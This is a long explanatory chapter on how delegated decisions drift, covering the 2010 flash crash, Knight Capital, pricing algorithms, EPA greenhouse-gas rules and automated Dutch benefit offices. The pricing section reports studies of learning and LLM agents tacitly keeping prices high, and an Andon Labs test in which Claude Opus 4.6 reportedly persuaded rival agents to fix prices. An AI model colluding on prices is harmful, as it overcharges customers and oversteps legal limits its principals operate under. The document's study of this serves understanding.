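Stock and futures exchanges use software that automatically halts trading when prices move too far too fast, so nobody has to give an order like the Air Force's in 2003. On 6 May 2010, one such halt stopped trading for five seconds at the bottom of one of the fastest falls ever in American share prices. The programs behind the fall were making ordinary tactical decisions about when to buy and sell. Pricing programs make similar decisions for shops and petrol stations, and some of them appear to have learned to keep prices high.

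### The crash of 6 May 2010

Prices had been falling all day, partly because of fears about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so selling it protects a shareholder if prices fall. This account comes from a joint report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American shares and futures. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes much of it.

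The company's managers decided to sell but left the timing to a program instructed only to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no minimum price or duration. The program sold the first 75,000 contracts in about twenty minutes. In a sale of similar size within the previous year, the company had used traders as well as programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

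Volume was a poor guide to demand. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long. They soon resold the contracts, largely to one another. In fourteen seconds just before the halt, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Each of those trades counted as volume, so the sell program sold faster.

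A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback can get. Suppose other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute. The program's sales per minute, S, then settle where S = 0.09 × (20,000 + kS).

| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Contracts the program sells per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,980 |
| 5 | 3,270 |
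| 10 | 18,000 |
| 12 | Rises every minute without limit |

The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes before the halt, or about 2,700 a minute, so it stayed well short of the runaway case. But buyers were disappearing at the same time, and by 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning.

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, paused trading in it for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to rise. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the Dow Jones index of leading shares had lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen.

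The pause did not cover individual shares, and some kept falling. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture dropped from about $40 to one cent between 2:46 and 2:49, and were back near $40 a minute later. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

### Fast traders behaving normally

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the accounts on each side. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, and classed the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders. This group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Together with the slower market makers, who also make money by buying from one investor and selling to another, it never held more than 6,000, compared with the 75,000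 the fund company was selling.

As prices fell, the fast traders' purchases and sales followed price changes much as they had on the three earlier days, but the slower market makers' pattern changed. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts at whatever price buyers were offering, and prices dropped further. The slower group kept what it had bought until trading resumed.

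This shows that the fast traders did not panic, but they still contributed to the fall in prices. On ordinary days they were good at buying the last contracts available at a price before it rose. They made 34 percent of all purchases that accepted a seller's standing offer, but 58 percent of the last hundred such purchases before a rise. They also routinely got rid of contracts within moments, which is harmless when long-term investors are ready to take them. On 6 May there were too few such investors, so the fast traders passed the selling pressure on instead of absorbing it.

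### Disputed causes

In 2015 American authorities accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash. Sarao, who traded futures from London, had been spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel to give a false impression of supply. He later admitted to manipulating the E-mini price on at least twelve days, including 6 May, according to the CFTC (2016). According to a court order reported by Hedgeweek, his orders that day represented $170 million to more than $200 million of selling pressure, or 20 to 29 percent of all offers to sell.

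Sarao cancelled his orders at 2:40 p.m. in New York, a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall. The orders may have weakened the market before then, but when Aldrich and colleagues analysed the complete list of waiting orders, millisecond by millisecond, they found that offers far from the current price, like Sarao's, had almost no effect on later prices. They think the official explanation fits the data better. They could not rule out that some firm's program reacted to Sarao's orders and withdrew, because nobody outside the firms knows which signals their programs used.

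Critics also questioned the official account of the sell program. The data company Nanex argued that the program had only posted offers and waited for buyers, so it could not have pushed the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, had the program's own trading records. Kirilenko and colleagues report that half of the program's orders did wait for buyers, but the other half accepted the best price available. Menkveld and Yueshen also suggest that the usual link between markets broke. Normally, when the E-mini gets cheap, traders buy it and sell the equivalent shares, which spreads the pressure across both markets. Without those traders, the fund company could sell only to whoever was in the futures market.

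The evidence that speed itself did damage comes from *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012), which compares five crashes using a model that predicts how far prices should fall for a sale of a given size. Prices fell more than predicted in 2010 and less than predicted in 1929, when the selling was slower. Five crashes are a small sample, and markets in 1929 were also less closely connected, which may have protected them. But the comparison supports the view that the same sale, spread over an afternoon, would have done much less harm.

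No one in these explanations wanted the crash. The fund company wanted protection against falling prices, and Sarao wanted small price movements he could profit from.

### Knight Capital

An error in a single firm can do similar damage when nothing stops it automatically. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of the trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who had copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight order servers. The eighth still had old code that could no longer tell when it had completed a customer's order, so it kept buying and selling, and made 4 million trades from 212 small orders.

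Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails about the fault before the market opened, but the messages were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position growing in one account and could not tell where it came from. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run the old code as well. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight had kept the formal authority to stop trading, but for 45 minutes its staff could not work out what to switch off.

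### Why a five-second stop worked

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far too fast. The Chicago exchange's version checked for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. One sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If the chain would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a percent, the software paused trading. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction that matched the waiting orders at a single price.

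Five seconds is a long time for trading programs, though too short for most people to act. Nothing traded during the pause, so falling prices could not set off further sales, and buyers had time to post offers without the price dropping past them. No bad news explained the fall either, so many investors still thought shares were worth what they had been at 2:30.

Prices rose after the pause even though the sell program kept selling. It sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, more than it had sold before the pause and in less time. The market could absorb these sales once buyers had come back.

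Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that, from about the time the crash began, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, and returned once they could tell which prices were old. The pause and the labels came so close together that one crash is not enough evidence to separate their effects.

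Other halts have worked less well. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused its stock market for fifteen minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed it for the day after 7 percent. Investors hurried to sell before the market shut, it closed early twice in four days, and the regulator abandoned the rule. American exchanges had adopted pauses for individual shares because of the 2010 crash. On 24 August 2015 these pauses halted trading more than a thousand times, which made it hard to price funds that held the halted shares. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two American regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but could be too short after major news. A pause won't bring back buyers at the old price if the shares really are worth less, for example because the company's factory has burned down.

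### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

A trading halt can end a crash because almost everyone wants the crash to end. But programs can also settle into a pattern that benefits their owners, and then nobody who controls them has a reason to interrupt it. The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed this using a simulated market in "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020).

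Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If each sets the best price it can while taking the other's price as given, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.93. With only those two prices to choose from, the paper's demand formula gives these profits per round, multiplied by 100:

| A firm's own price | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
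| 1.93 | 34 | 12 |
| 1.47 | 37 | 22 |

Whatever the rival does, the lower price earns more in that round. So two firms that look only one round ahead both charge 1.47 and earn 22 each, although they could both have earned 34.

Calvano and his co-authors gave each firm a program that used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. It works as follows:

1. The program keeps a table with a row for every combination of prices the two firms might have charged in the last round, and a column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 rows and 3,375 entries.
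2. Each entry is an estimate of what a price will earn in that situation, now and in all later rounds. A profit one round away counts for 95 percent of a profit today.
3. In each round the program usually charges the price with the highest estimate in the current row. Sometimes it tries a random price instead, and it does so less and less often.
4. It then moves the entry it has just used part of the way towards the profit it actually made, plus 95 percent of the best estimate in the row where it now finds itself.

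These steps don't mention cooperation, threats or even a rival, but the table records what tends to happen after each price, including the rival's reaction. Keeping the price at 1.93 forever is worth 34 ÷ 0.05, or 680. If the rival never reacted, undercutting it in every round would be worth 740, and the program would learn to undercut. If the rival instead answers a cut with one round at 1.47, after which both return to 1.93, cutting once is worth 37 + 0.95 × 22 + 0.95² × 680, or about 672. This is less than 680, so the estimate for the high price remains the highest.

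The two programs can reach a pair of rules like this by accident during random trials. Each program's rule is then the best reply to the other's, so neither program can improve its results by learning a different one.

In the simulations, programs that had finished learning typically captured 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made. To find out what kept prices high, the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its price too, and over the next few rounds both prices rose to roughly their earlier levels. The share of extra profit fell under conditions that also make human cartels fragile. It was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four, and it dropped sharply when the programs gave little weight to future profits.

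### Petrol stations

Firms rarely reveal how their pricing software works, so the best field evidence is indirect. "Algorithmic Pricing and Competition" (2024), by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, studies German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the authorities. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available in Germany around 2017. There was no list of users, so the economists looked for stations that suddenly changed their behaviour in ways the software would explain, such as changing prices more often and reacting faster to rivals.

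Stations with no competitor nearby earned no more after they adopted the software. In places with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it and rose if both did. The increase was 28 percent in the 2020 version of the paper, and it began only about a year after both had adopted.

Software that only predicted demand better should also have helped isolated stations, so the pattern points to competition between the stations. But it doesn't prove that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in "Competition in Pricing Algorithms" (2023) that speed can raise prices without such learning. If a station knows that the one across the road will match any cut within minutes, cutting wins it almost no customers. But that would normally raise margins quickly, and the delay of a year fits gradual learning better. The weakest point is that the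 economists had to guess which stations had adopted the software. Stations may also have adopted it because their margins were about to change. The economists partly dealt with this risk by predicting each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software.

### Traders that hold back

In "AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency" (first circulated in 2024), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a financial market in which several Q-learning programs have some information about an asset's true value. Each program can profit by trading on that information, but heavy trading moves the price towards the true value and reduces the profit left to make. The programs earn the most as a group if they all trade cautiously. They learned to do this without communicating, and earned more than competing traders would be expected to. As a result, other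 investors could learn less about the asset's value from its price.

The simulation produced this restraint in two ways, which Dou and his co-authors call artificial intelligence and artificial stupidity. The first occurred when there was little random trading by others. The programs could then infer from the price that one of them had traded too heavily, and they responded with a spell of aggressive trading that hurt everyone. The second occurred when there was too much random trading for that inference, and the programs held back because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that trades heavily and has bad luck lowers its estimate of how profitable heavy trading is. If the estimate is now too low, the program stops trading heavily and never gets the results that would correct it. An estimate that is too high gets corrected, because the program keeps trading heavily and gets worse results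 than expected. Luck affects the results of heavy trading more, so the programs drop it more often than they should.

### Collusion or bad learning

Several economists suspect that bad learning explains much of the earlier evidence too. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) found that seemingly collusive prices in their simulations came from programs that had not explored their options well enough. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2022) had each program learn from the price it had charged and also work out what its other prices would have earned in that round, and prices fell to near the competitive level.

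Calvano's forced price cuts are a partial answer, since a program that was stuck at a high price would not be expected to retaliate and then return to it. Prices in the simulations also stayed high when the programs explored for longer. Both mechanisms therefore seem to be real, and which one dominates depends on the market and the program's design. Customers face high prices either way at first, but over time better software would remove those that come from learning errors and might well strengthen those that rest on retaliation.

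A second objection is that the simulations are unrealistic. Such programs typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change every five minutes, 500,000 rounds would take almost five years, during which costs, products and competitors would all change. A firm could train its program in a simulation beforehand, but Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn (2022) found that high prices tend to collapse when programs that learned to maintain them face rivals they did not train against, because each program has learned to deal with one particular rival.

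Much of this objection does not apply to language models, because they start with general knowledge of how markets work. In "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a market modelled on Calvano's. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. When reminded that lower prices sell more units, agents charged less, though still more than the competitive price. In their written plans, many agents cited avoiding a price war as a reason not to cut prices.

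These markets were still simulated, and a model may recognise the situation from economics textbooks in its training data. A shop's managers might also add the reminder about sales without considering its effect on competition. But it is hard to argue that such behaviour takes years to learn.

Agents that can message one another may collude explicitly, without a tacit stage first. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run simulated vending machines, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded competing agents to charge the same prices, an agreement that would be illegal between real firms. The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

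### Answers to the five questions

| Question | The 2010 crash | Learned high prices |
|---|---|---|
| What did the principal delegate? | The timing of a large sale | The choice of each price |
| What larger outcome followed? | A market-wide collapse lasting minutes | Prices that stay above the competitive level |
| Would the principal have refused it? | Almost certainly, since the company sold much of its position near the bottom | Probably not, since profits rose |
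| What would reversal have cost? | Very little beforehand, when a minimum price would have slowed the sale, but much more once trades had gone through | Little effort for the firm, but it would give up the extra profit |
| Who ended up with the influence? | No one | The firms, at their customers' expense |

The crash was a strategic effect, but it involved no strategic control, because nobody set it as a goal and nobody could have steered it once it began. The pricing programs come closer to control, because they reliably reach a goal and return to it after a disturbance. The firm set that goal, which was profit, and the program cannot change it, but nobody chose the strategy of charging high prices and punishing price cuts.

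That strategy can also limit the firm. If a manager lowers a price to win customers, the rival's software will match it, and the manager may conclude that price cuts don't work in this market. The manager is still free to cut prices but has less real authority over what a cut achieves, partly because of how the rival's program learned to respond to the firm's own.

The loss falls mainly on customers, who delegated nothing and may never notice that they are paying three cents more for a litre of petrol. Competition law offers them limited help because American and European law generally require some agreement or coordination between firms before high prices count as illegal collusion. A manager who discovers what the program is doing and leaves it running has knowingly accepted the outcome, so it no longer counts as drift. But while this requirement stands, the firm has little reason to investigate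 what its program is doing.

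## A US agency and the reach of the Clean Air Act

Unlike many owners of pricing programs, Congress usually knows what its delegates are doing, because federal agencies must publish their rules. But it may still be unable to stop them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated greenhouse gases for sixteen years under a law that Congress passed in 1970, when the public worried mainly about smog and soot. Judges and politicians still disagree about whether Congress gave the agency that power.

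Legislatures delegate partly because they don't know enough to write the details. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explain that a law cannot spell out the best policy when that policy depends on technical knowledge that keeps changing. In 1970 nobody knew how far factories could cut their emissions, or at what cost. Vague wording also lets legislators who disagree vote for the same bill and leaves the agency to take the blame for unpopular details.

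### Why Congress can't simply reverse an agency

McCubbins and colleagues argue that Congress often cannot correct bureaucratic drift, even when it sees exactly how an agency has departed from the law's intent.

Suppose the House of Representatives prefers a policy of 4 and the Senate a policy of 6, on a scale where higher numbers mean stricter rules. They compromise on a law that sets policy at 5. The agency prefers 6 and interprets the law accordingly. The House would pass a bill to restore 5, but the Senate now has the policy it wants and refuses. Policy stays at 6, although neither chamber's preferences have changed.

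| Agency's policy | Bills both chambers prefer to it | Where policy ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | None that restores 5 | Between 5.5 and 6 |
| 6 | None | 6 |
| 7 | Anything between 5 and 7 | Between 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Anything between 4 and 8 | Between 4 and 6 |

An agency at 5.5 is just as safe, and can move towards 6 in any number of steps. An agency that prefers 7 does best to stop at 6, because going further would unite the chambers against it. Even then, they might not return to 5, since the Senate would insist on something closer to 6.

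The President can veto bills, which widens the agency's range. If the President's ideal is 7, the agency can move policy to 7 unless two thirds of each chamber would vote to override a veto. Presidents also appoint the heads of most agencies and can fire many of them. As McCubbins and colleagues point out, this means a President can move policy without the agreement of either chamber.

The model assumes a single round. An agency that needs a budget every year has more reason to satisfy both chambers. However, *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, a study of the EPA from 1977 to 1985, found that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency that has ample resources and is eager to use them.

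Because correcting an agency is so hard, McCubbins and colleagues expect Congress to rely on procedure. An agency that must announce a proposal, take comments and publish its reasons cannot present Congress with a policy already in place. The delay gives the coalition that passed the law time to object while its compromise is still in force.

McCubbins and colleagues take their main example from the Clean Air Act, but in that case a court, not the agency, changed the policy. EPA had concluded that states could let very clean air get dirtier as long as it still met national standards. In 1972 a federal judge ruled that the Act forbade this, on what McCubbins and colleagues consider thin evidence of Congress's intent. Congress argued about the ruling for five years and then enacted much the same policy. McCubbins and colleagues warn against taking that vote as proof that Congress had wanted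 the policy in the first place, because by 1977 enough legislators favored the court's policy to block a return to EPA's.

### From car exhaust to power stations

The greenhouse gas dispute began with vehicles. The Clean Air Act requires EPA's administrator to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the administrator's judgment, contributes to pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The passage is 112 words long, according to *Making Sense of the EPA Endangerment Finding Rule*, from the conservative think tank AEI.

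In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned EPA to apply this passage to greenhouse gases. EPA refused in 2003, saying it had no such authority and would not use it if it did. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), by five votes to four. It held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, and that EPA needed a reason grounded in the Act for declining to regulate them. The Court did not order the agency to find a danger, as EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) stresses, but it left EPA little room to avoid deciding whether there was one.

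In December 2007, EPA staff drafted a finding. The White House of President George W. Bush would not open the e-mail containing it, so EPA did not issue an endangerment finding until December 2009, under President Barack Obama. That finding concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, and the first vehicle standards followed in 2010.

Later rules built on that finding. Carbon Brief's *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?* describes how EPA relied on it for power plants, then for methane from oil and gas wells, and cited its evidence again in a 2016 finding on aircraft. For power plants EPA said that it did not need to make a new finding at all. Each rule was easier to justify because of the ones before it, and much of the argument was about a few words:

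| Year | Words at issue | EPA's reading | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | "Air pollutant" | Leaves out greenhouse gases | Rejected it in 2007 |
| 2009 | "Endanger" | Greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare | An appeals court upheld the finding in 2012 |
| 2010 | "Any air pollutant", in the rules on permits | Includes greenhouse gases, but only from very large sources | Rejected most of it in 2014 |
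| 2015 | "Best system of emission reduction" | Includes replacing coal power with gas, wind and solar | Suspended it in 2016, rejected it in 2022 |
| 2026 | "Air pollution", in the vehicle passage | Means only local or regional pollution | No ruling yet |

The permit dispute shows how one interpretation of a statute can force an agency into another. The Act requires permits for sources that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, a threshold that is high for soot but very low for carbon dioxide. Applied literally to greenhouse gases, it would have covered schools and office buildings, and the number of sources holding one kind of permit would have risen from about 15,000 to about six million. EPA therefore raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to at least 75,000 tons. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency cannot rewrite numbers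 in a statute. But it let EPA limit greenhouse gases from plants that already needed permits for other pollutants. Those plants produced 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, compared with the 86 percent that EPA's version would have covered.

The Clean Power Plan of 2015 was a much larger step. The Act lets EPA base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", which the agency had usually taken to mean equipment or methods used at the plant. The plan treated the whole electricity grid as the system. A coal plant's owner could meet the limits by running the plant less and paying for gas or wind power instead. EPA expected coal's share of American electricity to fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030.

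The Supreme Court suspended the plan before it took effect, and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) ruled six to three that EPA could not require such a shift. The majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming power over a matter of great economic and political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of vague words. The majority noted that EPA had found this power in a seldom-used provision, after Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme.

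### Overreach or a broad grant

Critics say EPA is making national energy policy through definitions. The legislators who voted for cleaner car exhaust in 1970 were not deciding how much coal the country should burn in 2030. In EPA's collection of reactions to the repeal, Senator Cynthia Lummis says the 2009 finding "never received proper congressional debate or approval". The Kentucky Attorney General and more than twenty other states argue that the finding does not fit the Act's text or history.

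Defenders reply that Congress chose broad words on purpose. The Act's definition of effects on "welfare" has included effects on weather and climate since 1970. The Senate passed its version of the 1970 amendments unanimously (Manheim 2020, *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*). In 1977 Congress changed the passage on vehicles so that EPA could act on a reasonable expectation of harm. Later amendments took away much of EPA's discretion elsewhere in the Act but left that passage broad. Justice Elena Kagan argued in her *West Virginia* dissent that Congress delegates in general terms so that agencies can deal with problems it did not foresee, including big ones.

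Both sides cite what Congress did afterwards, and the record looks much like the model:

- In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, but the Senate never voted on it.
- In 2010 the Senate refused, by 53 votes to 47, to overturn the endangerment finding.
- In 2011 the House voted 255 to 172 to end EPA's authority over greenhouse gases, and a similar measure in the Senate failed on a tie.
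- In 2015 both chambers voted to cancel the Clean Power Plan, and Obama vetoed the resolution.

These votes show that no side had enough support to change what EPA was doing, not that Congress approved of it. That left the choice to whoever ran the agency.

The broad-grant reading is the stronger one for the endangerment finding, because the Act asks the administrator to judge which pollutants are dangerous and lists climate among the things to protect. It is weaker for the Clean Power Plan, because deciding how the country should generate its electricity is a strategic choice, and the words "best system" give little support for letting the agency make it. But critics can't point to much that the plan changed, since it never took effect and cheap gas and renewables still cut coal's share of electricity generation to about 19 percent by 2020.

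### The repeal

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a review of the endangerment finding. EPA rescinded it on 12 February 2026, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for road vehicles. In its proposal, EPA had also argued that climate science was too uncertain, but it justified the final rule on the grounds that Congress never authorised vehicle standards aimed at global climate change and that such standards could not materially affect it.

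According to the law firm Davis Polk, EPA now reads "air pollution" as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which EPA says was the usual meaning in 1970. EPA also objects that the 2009 finding was based on the danger from worldwide emissions but on the contribution of American vehicles alone. It adds that a decision of this size belongs to Congress.

*Hot Take on the Endangerment Repeal* answers that this seems to conflict directly with *Massachusetts*, where the Court considered the same argument about Congress. The Act's treatment of the ozone layer, another global problem, is harder to interpret. The detailed rules Congress added in 1990 show that the Act is not confined to local pollution, but EPA's supporters can reply that Congress deals with global problems by writing specific rules for them.

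The Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) could also affect the outcome. Since 1984, judges had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, a practice called Chevron deference after a case about EPA's reading of this same Act. *Loper Bright* ended that practice, and judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. EPA cites the change as a reason to abandon its 2009 interpretation, but its new interpretation gets no deference either.

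Ending deference limits what agencies can do with vague wording, but it gives the power they lose to judges, not Congress. It also makes interpretations harder to change. Under the old practice, a new administration could often replace one reasonable reading with another. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program points out that if the courts now agree that the Act gives EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, future administrations could not regulate them under it. Only Congress could restore that authority, and it has struggled to pass climate legislation in either direction.

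The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026, so there are no federal greenhouse gas standards for new road vehicles. Health and environmental groups, 24 states and an electric vehicle trade association have asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn it. By mid-August the court had not set a schedule for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), published on Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to climate regulation. The court had still not ruled on 3 November, as Jones (2026) reports in *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* notes that if the case reaches the Supreme Court, all five justices in the 2007 majority will be gone, while three of the four dissenters remain.

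In September EPA also repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to withdraw the findings behind them. States and cities including Chicago, Denver and New York have sued over that too, according to *Cities, states sue EPA over power plant emissions rollback* (Lawrence, 2026).

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Everyone involved could follow these disputes as they happened, but often a legislature first has to find out that something has changed. In "Congressional Oversight Overlooked" (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways to do this. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, through hearings, audits and studies. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give other people the means to notice problems and complain, such as access to documents, a chance to comment on proposals and the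 right to sue.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms to patrols. Patrols use up legislators' time on decisions that bother nobody. With fire alarms, voters do most of the watching, and legislators can focus on the decisions that voters complain about. A Congress that holds few hearings may therefore be supervising its agencies better than it appears to.

Patrols can miss gradual change because inspectors usually compare this year with last year. If they accept changes of up to 5 percent a year, an agency can more than double the reach of a rule in fifteen years without failing an inspection. Comparing each year with the original law would reveal the change, but only if somebody wrote down at the start what the law was supposed to cover. Sampling individual decisions can also miss the change, because each decision may be lawful and sensible on its own.

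Fire alarms depend on a single step hurting somebody enough that they complain. That person must also know what happened, and someone refused a benefit by a computer program may not. People who gain from a change stay quiet, and organised groups are louder than scattered ones. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined the public comments on a reform of how Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help.

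None of this explains what happened with greenhouse gases. The alarms worked from the start, when petitioners complained in 1999 that EPA was doing too little. The Clean Power Plan drew more than four million public comments, and coal companies and states went to court over it. Better monitoring would have changed little, because Congress heard the complaints but could not agree on a response, so the courts responded instead. The procedures matter more in the present litigation, because groups and states have petitioned EPA to reconsider the repeal, arguing that the agency relied on technical analyses done after the public had commented.

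### Who would have refused, and who gained

Congress delegated to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the judgment of which pollutants are dangerous and how much their sources can reduce them. The EPA then regulated greenhouse gases from vehicles nationwide and tried to change how the country produces electricity. The vehicle standards resulted from its finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous, but the change in electricity production happened mostly for other reasons.

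Kahn's test has no single answer here. We cannot ask the Congress of 1970 what it would have refused, and later chambers disagreed. The House of 2011 would have refused the endangerment finding, but the Senate of 2010 would not have. Both chambers voted against the Clean Power Plan, which makes that case clearer, but they were not the chambers that had passed the law. If the enacting Congress meant its words to cover problems it could not foresee, stopping EPA in 2015 would itself have gone against that Congress's wishes.

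A President could easily reverse what EPA had done, but Congress would have found it nearly impossible. EPA finalized its repeal about six months after proposing it, though carmakers had planned around the standards for sixteen years. But other decisions had come to depend on EPA's authority. In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously blocked a federal lawsuit against power companies over their emissions because Congress had given the matter to EPA. If EPA has no such power, companies may lose that protection and could face lawsuits instead of regulations.

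Presidents gained the most influence. Obama used EPA to pursue much of what the Senate had declined to pass, and Trump used it to undo that work, both without a new law. Neither had full strategic control, because the courts stopped Obama's largest plan and could still stop Trump's repeal. EPA seems to have less of an agenda of its own than the critics suggest. In the 2000s it told the courts that it could not regulate greenhouse gases, then it spent years defending its power to do so, and now it again denies having that power.

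## Benefit offices that moved decisions into software

Even when everyone agrees on what a law means, officials have to apply it to each person who asks for money or a permit. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that front-line officials' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If a hundred caseworkers each turn away applicants whose papers are slightly out of order, the programme has a stricter rule than the one the legislature passed, even if no agency head ordered this bureaucratic drift.

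Software can end caseworkers' discretion by treating every applicant alike. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) followed two Dutch agencies as they moved decisions into software, one awarding student grants and the other collecting traffic fines. They found that discretion had passed to the people who designed the systems.

### Three stages in the Netherlands

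At first, officials decided each student's grant individually, working from a file. They had to judge whether an applicant was both gifted and poor, and they knew many of the students. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, initially to store records and print letters. But a computer could print a standard letter only if officials sorted cases into standard categories, which required standard criteria and standard information. Automating one step therefore removed some judgment from the step before it. By the early 1980s the official was still formally responsible for each decision, but did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law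 set out the assessment in detail in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected.

From about 1996 the agency began to do without the clerks as well. Students entered their own data, and the system collected details such as incomes from the tax authority and other agencies.

Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. Under a new law, cameras photographed number plates and a computer sent out fixed fines. Drivers could still appeal, but proving that a road sign was missing no longer reduced the fine.

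| | Official with a file | Official at a screen | System that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Stores records | Assesses cases | Runs the whole process |
| Human part in a case | Full | Partial | None, unless the citizen objects |
| Room for judgment in a case | Ample | Little | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |

Bovens and Zouridis see advantages in the last stage, where software makes the decision without any information about who came by car. They cite research that found decisions were legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of a decision and civil servants relied on it too heavily, which looks like automation bias. The middle stage, in which an official decides with the help of a screen, may therefore be the worst of the three.

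But designers have to turn the law into instructions a computer can follow, and in doing so they choose how to define vague terms and which agencies' data to link. A court rejected the way designers at the grants agency had translated the rules on travel expenses. When a designer misreads a rule, the mistake affects every applicant until somebody changes the code, rather than only the applicants one official handles.

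Bovens and Zouridis call the change "insidious". Politicians and administrators approved the new regulations and the spending on computers, but never openly debated whether they wanted this kind of agency. That fits the definition of drift, although the study covers only two agencies and doesn't measure how far the designers' choices departed from what the legislature wanted. In Australia, a public inquiry later documented a much larger departure.

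### How Robodebt calculated a debt

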